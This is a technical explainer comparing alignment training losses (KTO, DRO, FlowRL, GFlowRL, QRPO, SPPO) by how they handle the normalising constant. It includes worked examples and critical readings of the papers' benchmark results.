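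The reference point is related to the prompt constant. The model's implied reward for a completion is βℓ + V(x), and the average implied reward of its own completions is βz₀ + V(x). Subtracting the average from the completion's reward leaves β(ℓ − z₀), so V(x) cancels here too, and KTO compares the completion with what the model would usually write. At the ideal model in the example, z₀ is 0.323. Completion C is 0.650 above the model's average reward of 1.350, and B is 0.350 below it.

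Estimating z₀ is also far easier than estimating Z(x), because it averages log-ratios without exponentiating them. If rewards are normal with σ = 1 and the model is ideal, ten draws determine βz₀ with a standard error of 0.32, whatever β is. However, KTO has no finite target for a completion. Its training signal is strongest at the reference point and weakens in both directions, so completions to which the model assigns very low probability have little influence, whether they are good or bad. KTO also discards the size of the rewards, which UltraFeedback supplies and Reward Partitioning Optimization is designed to use.

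### How Reward Partitioning Optimization compares

The first version of the paper trained three sizes of Flan-T5, an older family of instruction-following models, on UltraFeedback with τ = 1. The table shows how often a judge preferred Reward Partitioning Optimization's answer to each alternative's.

| Model | Judge | Against SFT | Against KTO | Against DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million) | Mistral | 82.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
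| Large (783 million) | Mistral | 84.2 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| XL (2.85 billion) | Mistral | 83.0 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| Small | Llama | 63.7 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| Large | Llama | 73.0 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| XL | Llama | 68.4 | 61.2 | 67.2 |

The method wins every comparison, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The two judges differ by 10 to 32 points on the same pair of methods. The win rates against SFT, KTO and DRO are also almost the same in most rows, which is odd. Either KTO and DRO hardly improved on SFT, or the judges were responding to some feature that only the new method's answers have, such as their length. Faye and colleagues used the same temperature and learning rate for all the methods, which may have put some at a disadvantage, since the best values can differ between losses.

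Neither version of the paper includes DPO as a baseline, although UltraFeedback is a standard dataset for it. Reward Partitioning Optimization is meant for data with isolated scores and no pairs, but its estimate of the constant requires several completions of the same prompt. Where those exist, one can form pairs and train with DPO or REBEL, which need no constant. It is unknown whether Reward Partitioning Optimization would beat either of them.

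The revised 2026 version adds Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as judges. It also tests the method's components. Faye and colleagues conclude from an ablation without V̂(x) that the normalisation matters. Removing the constant makes every target equal to r/τ, so when all of a prompt's completions score well, training pushes all of them up. The ablation supports some adjustment for each prompt, but it does not show whether an average of exponentiated rewards works better than the plain average reward, which is simpler and less noisy.

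Faye and colleagues also trained on only part of the completions, and report that performance degrades when prompts have too few different completions. However, keeping 75% of the completions gave a higher win rate against SFT than keeping all of them, for all six models and both judges. The smallest Flan-T5, for example, had a win rate of 83.8% with 75% of the completions and 81.4% with all of them.

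Raising τ from 1 to 5 also improved all 12 win rates over the standard configuration, as did adding a little noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the rewards. A higher τ might help, but there is no obvious reason why noisier scores or less data should. More likely, the ablation runs differed from the main runs in some other way, perhaps in the settings or the evaluation, that shifted the win rates by a point or two.

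Comparisons within a single ablation are safer. As the noise rose from 0.1 to 1.0, GPT-4o's win rates for the six models fell by 5.8 to 7.4 points, including a drop from 89.6% to 83.7% for Llama-3-8B. In the first version of the paper, the rewards have a standard deviation of one. If that is also true here, the strongest noise is as large as the differences in reward that it obscures, and the models still beat SFT easily. The method is robust to noise in that sense, but if its success depended mostly on the exact rewards, the win rates should have fallen further.

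## Learning the constant with an extra model

Estimating the constant from sampled rewards requires several scored completions of the same prompt. Records of real conversations rarely contain them, because a user usually gets one answer and gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With only one completion, there is no variance to minimise, and the estimate equals that completion's own reward. But a network that predicts V(x) from the prompt can use what it learned from similar prompts. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a network in Direct Reward Optimization (DRO).

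### One error, two networks

DRO trains a policy π_θ and a value network V_φ(x) together. Its loss is the average of ½u², where u is the part of the reward that the two networks fail to explain:

u(x,y) = r(x,y) − V_φ(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Richemond and colleagues write τ for β. For a single completion, the two gradients are

value network: −u ∇V_φ(x)

policy: −βu ∇log π_θ(y|x)

A positive error therefore raises both the predicted constant and the completion's probability. In the example with completions A, B and C (rewards of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1), if V_φ starts at zero, the errors are 0, 1 and 2, so training doesn't yet push any completion's probability down. If the completions come from the reference model, V_φ first moves towards their average reward of 0.7, where the errors are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. As the policy improves, the best value of V_φ rises until it reaches the true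 constant of 1.027.

Multiplying out the policy gradient gives

−β [ (r − V_φ) ∇log π_θ − (β/2) ∇(log(π_θ/π_ref))² ]

The first part resembles GRPO's update, with V_φ in place of the group average, and the second pulls the log-ratio towards zero. In GRPO, subtracting the group average only reduces noise, because the completions come from the current model. DRO uses a fixed dataset, so changing V_φ also changes the average update.

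Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's update by β because doing so worked better. They suspect this is because the loss responds very differently to the two sets of parameters. Their printed algorithm also drops β from the second part of the update, which makes no difference at their default of β = 1.

They prove that only the ideal model and the true constant bring the loss to zero, if the data cover every completion the reference model can produce. With one completion per prompt, the data don't determine how the reward is split between V_φ and the log-ratio. If the reward is 2, then V_φ = 2 with an unchanged policy gives zero loss, and so does V_φ = 0 with a log-ratio of 2/β. The split depends on how fast each network learns and how well V_φ generalises from other prompts. With several completions, raising V_φ by c and lowering all their log-ratios by c/β still leaves the loss unchanged,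 so likelihood displacement remains possible.

### How an error in the constant spreads

Suppose that V_φ(x) is too high by δ. The target log-ratio of each completion becomes

(r(x,y) − V(x) − δ)/β

which is lower than the correct target by δ/β. An error of 0.2 multiplies every target probability by 0.82 if β = 1, and by 0.14 if β = 0.1. The shift is the same for all completions of a prompt, so a pairwise loss would cancel it. With only one completion, nothing cancels it, and the error can decide whether training raises or lowers that completion's probability. In the example, B should have a log-ratio of −0.027, but a constant of 0.7 gives it a target of +0.3.

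No model can shift the log-probabilities of all completions by the same amount, since probabilities sum to one. Richemond and colleagues therefore bound the error in the model that training actually reaches. Let π_V be the best policy for a fixed, possibly wrong V, let μ be the distribution that supplies the data, and let V^π be the average residual of π_V under μ. Then, for every completion,

|log(π_V/π*)| ≤ (2/β) · max |(V^π − V)(1 − π_V/μ)|

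where the maximum is over all completions of the prompt. If V is 0.7 in the example and the data come from the reference model, the best fit is 0.225, 0.322 and 0.453, as it was for the Kimi loss. The bound allows an error of 0.54 in any log-probability, and the largest actual error is 0.23, for A. The bound is zero when μ equals π_V, which agrees with the result that a wrong constant does no harm on the model's own completions. For long texts from another model it is much less informative, because the ratio π_V/μ can be enormous.

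### DRO's results and the charge of instability

DRO is now mainly of historical interest. Richemond and colleagues tested it only on two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback, scaling the rewards to zero mean and unit variance, and used Google's PaLM 2 as judge. They compared DRO with KTO but not with DPO. For KTO, they labelled a completion as good if its reward was above the average of its training batch.

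| Comparison | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the untrained model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the untrained model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations of the direct comparisons are about one point, so DRO's lead is larger than the noise, but it shrinks as the model grows. KTO performed best at the largest of the three values of β tested, so a larger one might have improved it. KTO also had only the good-or-bad labels, whereas DRO had the full scores. Length may have contributed too, since DRO's answer is longer in all eight pairs of sample answers in the paper, including for a prompt that asks only whether a review is good or bad.

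Faye and colleagues later argued that the value function is hard to approximate stably and that training it jointly with the policy couples the two too tightly. Their own method beat DRO, but all methods in the comparison used the same learning rate, so the result doesn't show that instability caused DRO's weaker performance. The concern predates language-model alignment. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pointed out that learning from another policy's data is unstable when combined with function approximators such as neural networks. As a remedy, it proposed a consistency condition between a policy and its soft values, similar to the one DRO enforces.

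DRO's own experiments show little sensitivity to the learning rate. When Richemond and colleagues varied the value network's rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the win rate of the smaller model against the untrained one stayed between 76.8% and 79.1%, and the fastest rate did best. Varying both networks' rates together gave 73.7% to 78.9%. Sharing parameters between the two networks was far more harmful, as these win rates after 10,000 updates show:

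| Networks | One value for the whole batch | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value separate | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Policy and value shared | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Judging by the top row, a prompt-specific constant adds roughly 4.5 points here. A simpler variant without a value network, which minimises the variance of residuals across a batch of different prompts, beat the untrained model but did worse than DRO.

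So the two networks interfere when they share parameters, but these experiments don't show that joint training itself is unstable. However, the value network's target moves during training. In the example, it moves from 0.7 to 1.027 with β = 1 and to 1.839 with β = 0.1. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) attributes instability in joint training in general to such moving targets, and proposes training the value model first and then freezing it. This would also be valid in DRO, because V(x) depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A*-PO also fixes its constants before training the policy.

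### FlowRL and trajectory balance

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, September 2025) returned to a learned constant, this time for reasoning models. It used trajectory balance, a generative flow network loss that *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* had already applied to language models.

These networks build an object step by step, and their name comes from an analogy with flowing water. An amount Z enters at the starting point, the policy divides it at each step, and the amount that arrives at each finished object should equal that object's reward. For text, the starting point is the prompt and each step adds a token. Only one sequence of steps leads to a given completion, so the condition is simply

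Z(x) π(y|x) = R(x,y)

where R is a positive reward. Trajectory balance is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. With R = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), it becomes

L_TB = [ log Z_φ(x) + log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]²

Substituting V_φ(x) = β log Z_φ(x) turns this into DRO's squared error divided by β². Both losses therefore lead to the same ideal model.

FlowRL, by contrast, trains on the model's own new completions. Zhu and colleagues prove that, on these completions, trajectory balance has the same average gradient as KL(π_θ ‖ π*), apart from a factor of two. As with A*-PO, even a badly wrong constant therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Minimising KL(π_θ ‖ π*) is the same as maximising reward with the usual KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as matching a distribution instead of maximising reward, but this contrast holds only against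 methods with a weak KL penalty or none.

Four further choices adapt the loss to answers of up to 8,192 tokens:

- A small three-layer network predicts log Z_φ(x) from the average of the language model's internal vectors for the prompt.
- Rewards are normalised within each group, as in GRPO.
- Each log-ratio is divided by the length of its completion, because gradients otherwise explode.
- Clipped importance weights correct for completions from a slightly older copy of the model. Without them, average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

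Dividing by length changes the solution. If all completions have L tokens, the effective temperature is β/L. FlowRL's setting is equivalent to β = 1/15, so for answers of 1,000 tokens the effective temperature is 1/15,000. A completion with a reward 0.01 higher would get e^150 times the weight, which is practically reward maximisation. The ideal model would still keep different correct answers with equal rewards in roughly their original proportions. When lengths vary, an error in the constant no longer cancels exactly. An overestimate pushes the model towards longer answers, because it lowers the probability of short completions more strongly.

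Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with PPO and GRPO on six sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy was 48.4% for FlowRL, 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, so the leads of 5.1 and 10.0 points in the abstract apply only to the larger model. On the AMC 2023 problems, however, the smaller model scored lower with FlowRL (54.5%) than with GRPO (64.5%).

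On Codeforces programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,549 with FlowRL, 1,403 with PPO and 1,314 with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini also rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as those of PPO, the next most diverse method.

### GFlowRL removes the learned constant

Liu, Xu and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *GFlowRL* that the learned constant was FlowRL's weak point. Two of them, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, had also worked on FlowRL. In their view, the policy starts with billions of pretrained parameters and needs only small changes, while the network for Z_φ starts with random ones and must learn its task in the same few hundred updates. Its output is therefore mostly noise for much of training.

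To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced log Z_φ(x) with a random number at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 36.2% using random numbers and 35.6% using the learned constant. With Qwen2.5-32B, it was 44.7% using random numbers and 48.4% using the learned constant. These figures do not support the general claim that the learned constant offers almost no benefit, but a single run of each is not enough to prove that it helps at 32 billion parameters.

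FlowRL's design suggests another reason why noise does so little damage. Normalising the rewards makes their average zero for every prompt, and the log-ratios per token are small. The value of log Z_φ(x) that minimises the loss on a group is therefore close to zero for almost any prompt, which leaves the network little to learn. The noise is also small compared with the rewards, which have a standard deviation of 15 after they are multiplied by 1/β.

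Over 421 updates of a FlowRL run with Qwen2.5-7B, the median gradient norm, a measure of the size of the raw update, was about 1,100. The norm exceeded one million in 55 updates, first at step 106, and peaked at 9.6 × 10^16. The average was 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL, and neither exceeded 6.2. FlowRL's squared loss multiplies reward differences by 30, which explains some of the gap in ordinary updates but cannot explain the norms above one million. FlowRL still learned, possibly because the listed settings scale any gradient with a norm above 1 back to 1.

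### What takes the constant's place

GFlowRL uses the group of completions that GRPO-style training already generates for each prompt. Its substitute for log Z(x) is

Ẑ_log(x) = (1/G) Σ_i [ r(x,y_i)/β − log( π_old(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) ) ]

where G is the number of completions and π_old is the copy of the model that wrote them. This is the average residual divided by β. Unlike the estimator based on exponentiated rewards, it is not an estimate of the partition function until training has succeeded. Its expected value, multiplied by β, is the current model's average reward minus its KL penalty. In the example it starts at 0.7 and reaches 1.027 only for the ideal model. Because it contains no exponentials, a rare completion with a very high reward cannot dominate it.

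Training treats this average as a fixed number. At the first update after sampling, this doesn't change the gradient, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Without its other additions, GFlowRL would take the same step at that update as the variance loss in GVPO. But Liu and colleagues report that the variance loss barely improved the untrained model, apparently from 23.0% to 25.3%, while GFlowRL reached 40.9%. Most of that gap must come from the additions or the settings.

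One addition clips each completion's error before squaring it. Without clipping, accuracy was 37.0% rather than 40.9%, and the average gradient norm was about six times as large. The gain in accuracy may be overstated, because the 40.9% probably comes from a longer run. Liu and colleagues say that all their ablations ran for 100 updates, but the full method reached at most 38.2% in another ablation.

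The printed formulas also appear to contain two mistakes. The average uses whole log-ratios, but the loss divides them by length, so the errors in a group would not average to zero. The clipping limits are meant to leave more room for raising a completion's probability than for lowering it, but as printed they do the opposite.

### Scores at each model size

The table gives average accuracy on the six mathematics sets and ratings on Codeforces. The two Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

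| Model | Measure | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mathematics | 75.8% | Diverged | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mathematics | 82.4% | Diverged | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Codeforces | 1,314 | 1,549 | 1,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Codeforces | 1,936 | 1,904 | 2,048 |

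The GRPO figure for the 14-billion-parameter model is DeepCoder's, which uses an improved version of GRPO. For Qwen2.5-32B, the paper's text gives GFlowRL's average as 49.4%, but the six scores in its table average 50.4%.

GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL on the two Qwen2.5 models is hard to interpret. The FlowRL and GRPO scores match those of Zhu and colleagues on every test, so they seem to come from that paper. Zhu and colleagues generated eight completions per prompt during training, while the listed setting for GFlowRL is 16. The extra completions alone could account for part of the lead. The two papers also sampled answers differently during evaluation.

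FlowRL's failures on both mixture-of-experts models are better evidence of a practical problem. In these models, small differences in routing between generation and training make the gradient noisier, and Liu and colleagues think that the learned constant, combined with this noise, makes training diverge. GFlowRL also adds clipping, so its success does not show that removing the constant was enough. On the largest model, GFlowRL gained two points over the untrained model in 30 updates, whereas GRPO gained 1.1 points in 100.

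### From checkable answers to preference data

FlowRL and GFlowRL were tested mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Neither paper reports AlpacaEval results or a comparison with DPO. The closest test to preference training is red-teaming, where the rewards are noisier. FlowRL failed to converge there. The attacks GFlowRL learned succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method.

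An error in the constant has the same effect with preference data, because the formula δ/β does not depend on where the reward comes from. Training a new network in a few hundred updates should also be difficult with preference data, but this may not affect longer runs. Richemond and colleagues trained DRO for 20,000 to 40,000 updates and found it stable across a wide range of learning rates.

The success of random noise does not carry over to a fixed dataset, where a wrong constant changes what the policy learns. The noise would average out over many updates, leaving the same constant for every prompt. DRO's loss of 4.5 points with one value per batch is more relevant evidence.

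GFlowRL's group average also does not work with isolated ratings, because it requires several completions of each prompt. UltraFeedback has four completions per prompt, so one could compute the average from their scores and their probabilities under the current model. This would be equivalent to using GVPO's variance loss on fixed data, and that loss does not constrain the total probability of the four completions.

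## Transforming rewards so that the constant is known

One can change the rewards so that the constant for each prompt is known in advance, instead of sampling or learning it. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, does this by giving every prompt's rewards the same known distribution under the reference model. For a given β, the constant depends only on that distribution, so a short integral gives its value.

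### Ranks in place of rewards

QRPO replaces each reward with the share of reference completions that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = Pr( r(x,y') ≤ r(x,y) ), where y' is drawn from π_ref

A completion that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference model's completions therefore has a quantile reward of 0.9.

Suppose that rewards vary continuously, so that ties never occur. The chance that a random reference completion has a quantile reward of at most 0.3 is then 30%, because these completions are by definition the lowest-scoring 30%. The same holds for any other share, so the quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is the average of exp(R_q/β) over this uniform distribution:

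Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The prompt, the reward model and the reference model have all dropped out of the formula. With V = β log Z, the pointwise loss becomes

L_QRPO = [ R_q(x,y) − V − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

For β of 0.1 or less, Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1 in Z and use V ≈ 1 + β log β. This is accurate to five decimal places at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it would give 1 instead of 0.541.

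The algorithm does most of its work before training:

1. Score every completion in the dataset and compute its log-probability under the reference model.
2. For each prompt, sample n completions from the reference model and score them too.
3. Set R_q to the share of these n rewards that are no higher than the reward of the dataset's completion.
4. Train the model on the loss above, one completion at a time.

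One completion per prompt is enough, and the model generates no text during training. But QRPO needs a reward model or program that can score new completions, so stored user ratings, which Direct Reward Optimization can use, are not enough.

### The targets at β = 0.1

With β = 0.1, Z is 2,202 and V is 0.770. The target for a completion's log-ratio is (R_q − 0.770)/0.1.

| Quantile reward | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
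|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.70 | divided by 2,202 |
| 0.50 | −2.70 | divided by 15 |
| 0.77 | 0 | none |
| 0.90 | +1.30 | multiplied by 3.7 |
| 1 | +2.30 | multiplied by 10 |

Only the top 23% of the reference model's completions should gain probability, and even the best completion's probability can increase only about tenfold. In general, the limit on this increase is close to 1/β. The original rewards set no such limit, since a high enough reward could increase a completion's probability by any factor.

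The ideal model for quantile rewards is close to best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The match is exact if the reward is the logarithm of the quantile, with N = 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1. For the plain quantile, the match is approximate. At β = 0.1, an ideal QRPO model's answers have an average quantile of 0.90, compared with 0.917 for best-of-11.

### Where the sampling error went

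QRPO removes the error in the constant but adds one in the reward, because step 3 estimates the quantile from n samples. The standard deviation of this estimate is

√( R_q(1 − R_q)/n )

which is at most 0.5/√n. Dividing by β gives the error in the target log-ratio. With ten samples and β = 0.1, it is at most 1.6. By comparison, estimating V(x) from ten normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of one typically shifts every target by about 37.

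The quantile estimate is also right on average for any n, whereas the estimate of V(x) tends to be low. Because R_q enters the gradient of the squared loss linearly, its errors tend to cancel across many prompts. This may explain why QRPO can work with a single reference completion per prompt, even though each target is then very noisy.

Small values of β still require many reference completions. Keeping the error in the target log-ratio to at most 0.5 takes 100 completions at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 0.01. But the number grows only as 1/β², while the direct estimate needs exponentially many samples.

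### What ranks leave out

Quantiles preserve the order of the completions but not the size of the gaps between them. If the reference completions for one prompt score between 4.50 and 4.51 and those for another score between 1 and 5, QRPO sets the same range of targets for both. In the first case, the ranking may be mostly noise from the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a similar effect, but it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. Completions that score higher than everything the reference model writes all have a quantile of 1, so quantiles can't be used to rank them.

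In return, β has the same meaning whatever the scale of the rewards, so a value that works with one reward model is a reasonable first guess for another.

One can apply a further function f to the quantile and still compute the constant Z, because Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from t = 0 to 1. Matrenok and colleagues give Z for several choices of f, and the table lists the values for β = 0.1.

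| Function of the quantile t | Z | Quantile above which probability rises | Largest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 2,202 | 0.770 | 10 |
| √t | 3,965 | 0.686 | 5.6 |
| t² | 1,168 | 0.840 | 19 |
| log t | 0.091 | 0.787 | 11 |
| Inverse normal | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.9999997 | unlimited |

The inverse normal function turns the uniform quantiles into normally distributed rewards, which restores the long upper tail that many reward models produce. V is then 5 at β = 0.1, and only about one reference completion in 3.5 million should gain probability. Every prompt gets the same normal distribution, so the original gaps between its rewards are still lost. Restoring them would require estimating them, and the constant would again depend on an estimate. The last two functions also need a safeguard in practice, because a completion that scores below all n reference samples has an estimated quantile of 0,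 where both functions are minus infinity.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that the choice of function matters little when β is small. For smooth increasing functions with a finite value and a positive slope at t = 1, the ideal models converge as β shrinks, provided β is scaled by that slope. In the table, √t has a slope of one half and allows about half the growth of t, while t² has a slope of two and allows about twice as much. Their proof gives the leading term of the KL divergence between two such models as β times a difference of second derivatives. This can't be right, because swapping the two functions would flip the term's sign, and a KL divergence can't be negative. The conclusion still holds, because the true divergence shrinks faster, roughly as β².

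Real training does not reach the ideal model, and in preliminary experiments log t did slightly worse than t. On the project's website, Matrenok and colleagues describe a full comparison of the functions as an open question.

### Ties and rewards with few values

Quantile rewards are uniformly distributed only if there are no ties. In the example with completions A, B and C, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the quantile rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At β = 0.1, the exact Z is 5,374, more than twice the 2,202 given by the continuous formula. With the formula's constant, the three target probabilities would sum to 2.44. Tied completions all get the highest rank in their group, which makes quantile rewards larger than uniform ones, so the formula's constant is too low.

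For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues therefore estimate how often the reference model earns each reward, and sum over the values:

Z(x) = Σ_i p_i exp(F_i/β)

where p_i is the estimated probability of the i-th value and F_i is the probability of that value or a lower one. The constant once again depends on the prompt and on a sample. They did not test this version.

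Using quantiles as rewards would be awkward when answers are simply right or wrong, because the gap between the two rewards would almost vanish for the hardest problems. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer has a quantile of 1 and a wrong one has 1 − p, so the gap is p. At β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 when p is 0.05 and by about 8,100 when p is 0.9. Counting each tie as half when computing the quantiles would make the gap one half for every problem.

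### Small β lowers almost every completion

Matrenok and colleagues argue that pointwise targets prevent the drift that pairwise losses allow, because they give each completion a definite probability to reach. The pointwise loss does change if all log-ratios shift together, but a completion's target can still be lower than its probability under the reference model. To gain probability, a completion needs a reward above the 77th percentile at β = 0.1, about the 95th at 0.01 and the 99th at 0.001.

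The measurements agree with these thresholds. In one preference dataset, the preferred completions had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, training made the preferred completions more probable, after an initial dip, and the rejected ones less probable. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less probable. When the training completions came from the reference model, their probability fell at every β tested, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Likelihood displacement is part of the ideal solution in these cases, so it does not indicate that training has failed.

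The best chat results came from this low range. Matrenok and colleagues concede that such training relies on the network to generalise from bad completions to better ones, and does not control which completions gain probability. They saw results improve rapidly and then decline sharply, and they advise against very small β when a model must keep many different abilities.

They recommend several rounds at a larger β instead, replacing the reference model each time. With a fixed reward, N rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/N, as in GVPO. But if QRPO recomputes the quantiles against each new reference model, the limits on how much a completion's probability can grow in each round multiply. Two rounds at β = 0.1 then allow a completion to become 100 times as probable, the same as one round at 0.01. One round at 0.05 allows only a factor of 20.

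### Chat results against DPO, REBEL and SimPO

In the preprint, Matrenok and colleagues compare QRPO with DPO, REBEL (which fits differences in reward) and SimPO (which uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model). They trained 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 covered every combination of two starting models, two chat datasets, nine settings of β and the learning rate, and six ways of preparing the data. The other nine were for a coding task. The first chat dataset, Magpie-Air, has 98,000 training prompts with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model. The second is UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and most of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO.

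For each method, they chose the checkpoint with the best rewards on a validation set and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the raw win rate.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
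| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

QRPO has the highest length-controlled rate in three columns and ties for the highest in the fourth. It leads SimPO by at most 2.8 points and has no clear advantage on Mistral, where DPO's model also earned slightly higher rewards from ArmoRM on Magpie-Air than QRPO's. With Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO leads DPO by 10.4 points, but SimPO achieved most of the same gain.

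This is a fairer test than most, because every method was tried with the same number of settings and Matrenok and colleagues did not select models by their benchmark scores. Its main weakness is that they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs. The error bars on the rewards come from sampling answers three times from the same trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs. All nine SimPO settings also used a fixed margin of 0.5, although SimPO's performance can depend on the margin.

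The results support training on ranks against the reference model more directly than they support the exact formula for Z, which Matrenok and colleagues did not vary. The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003 and one reference completion per prompt, so each quantile was either 0 or 1 and V was 0.9976. At the start of training, a completion that loses to the reference sample gets a downward push about 410 times as strong as the upward push for a winner. The method therefore lowers the probability of completions that lose to a typical answer and barely changes the others. Setting V to exactly 1 would hardly change this.

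### How many reference completions help

To measure the benefit of better quantile estimates, Matrenok and colleagues varied n while training Llama on Magpie-Air. When the training completions came from the reference model, the average reward rose steadily with n. With the dataset's own, stronger completions, one or three reference rewards worked almost as well as many. They explain that these completions lie in the sparse upper tail of the reference model's rewards, where more samples add little information. This explanation fits the preferred completions better than the rejected ones, if the rejected ones really have an average quantile near 0.45.

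The better source of data depended on β. At β = 0.1, completions from the reference model gave better results than the dataset's, even with fairly few reference rewards. At β = 0.003, the dataset's completions gave the highest rewards, and completions from the reference model came close only with many more reference rewards. The extra samples take time to generate before training but can also be used as training data.

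### Programming problems

For the coding task, the researchers used 2,641 problems from the practice site LeetCode. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, with up to 100 tests per problem. They first trained the Llama model to imitate correct solutions, then sampled 20 programs for each problem and arranged them in ten pairs.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
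| Untrained | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| Imitation of correct solutions only | 18.8 ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

These results are only weak evidence that QRPO is better than DPO at coding. The intervals for QRPO (31.7 to 33.7) and DPO (28.8 to 31.6) nearly overlap, and again they reflect only repeated sampling from one trained model. The test set has only about 110 problems, so the choice of problems could easily shift a score by a few points. On the validation problems, DPO (31.7%) and QRPO (31.6%) nearly tied.

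Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to information that the other methods lose when they turn pass rates into preferences. But REBEL keeps the differences between pass rates and did worse than DPO, which keeps only their order. The best QRPO run also used its scores rather coarsely. With β = 0.01, the threshold for a positive target is 0.954 and the second-best of 20 programs has a quantile of 0.95, so only the best program for each problem has a positive target unless there are ties. Ties are probably common, because many programs pass all the tests or none, and they also make the continuous formula less accurate here.

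### Length bias

Matrenok and colleagues also tested whether the trained models favoured long answers. For each answer, they compared the implicit reward with the answer's length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implicit rewards after DPO and SimPO, but there was little sign of this after QRPO or REBEL. The trend was as strong for SimPO as for DPO, even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average.

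They suggest that ArmoRM's scores, which its developers adjusted to counteract length bias, lose this correction when they become binary preferences. If so, the benefit comes from using scores and has nothing to do with the constant, since REBEL cancels it. A weak link between length and implicit reward doesn't guarantee short answers. QRPO's Llama model on UltraFeedback has a raw win rate of 65.6% but a length-controlled rate of 49.8%, which suggests that its answers were much longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

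### SPPO: one half for every prompt

An earlier method also uses rewards between 0 and 1, but it replaces the constant with a fixed guess. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a game between two copies of a model, in which the better answer wins. They aim for a model that no other model beats more than half the time. They chose this approach because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can express such circular preferences.

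In each round of SPPO, the reward of a completion is its probability of beating a random completion from the current model π_t, written P(y ≻ π_t). The ideal next model is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z(x)

This is the usual ideal solution with π_t as the reference model and β = 1/η. SPPO replaces log Z(x) with η/2, which gives the loss

L_SPPO = [ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η( P(y ≻ π_t) − ½ ) ]²

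A completion that wins more than half its comparisons should gain probability, and one that wins fewer should lose it.

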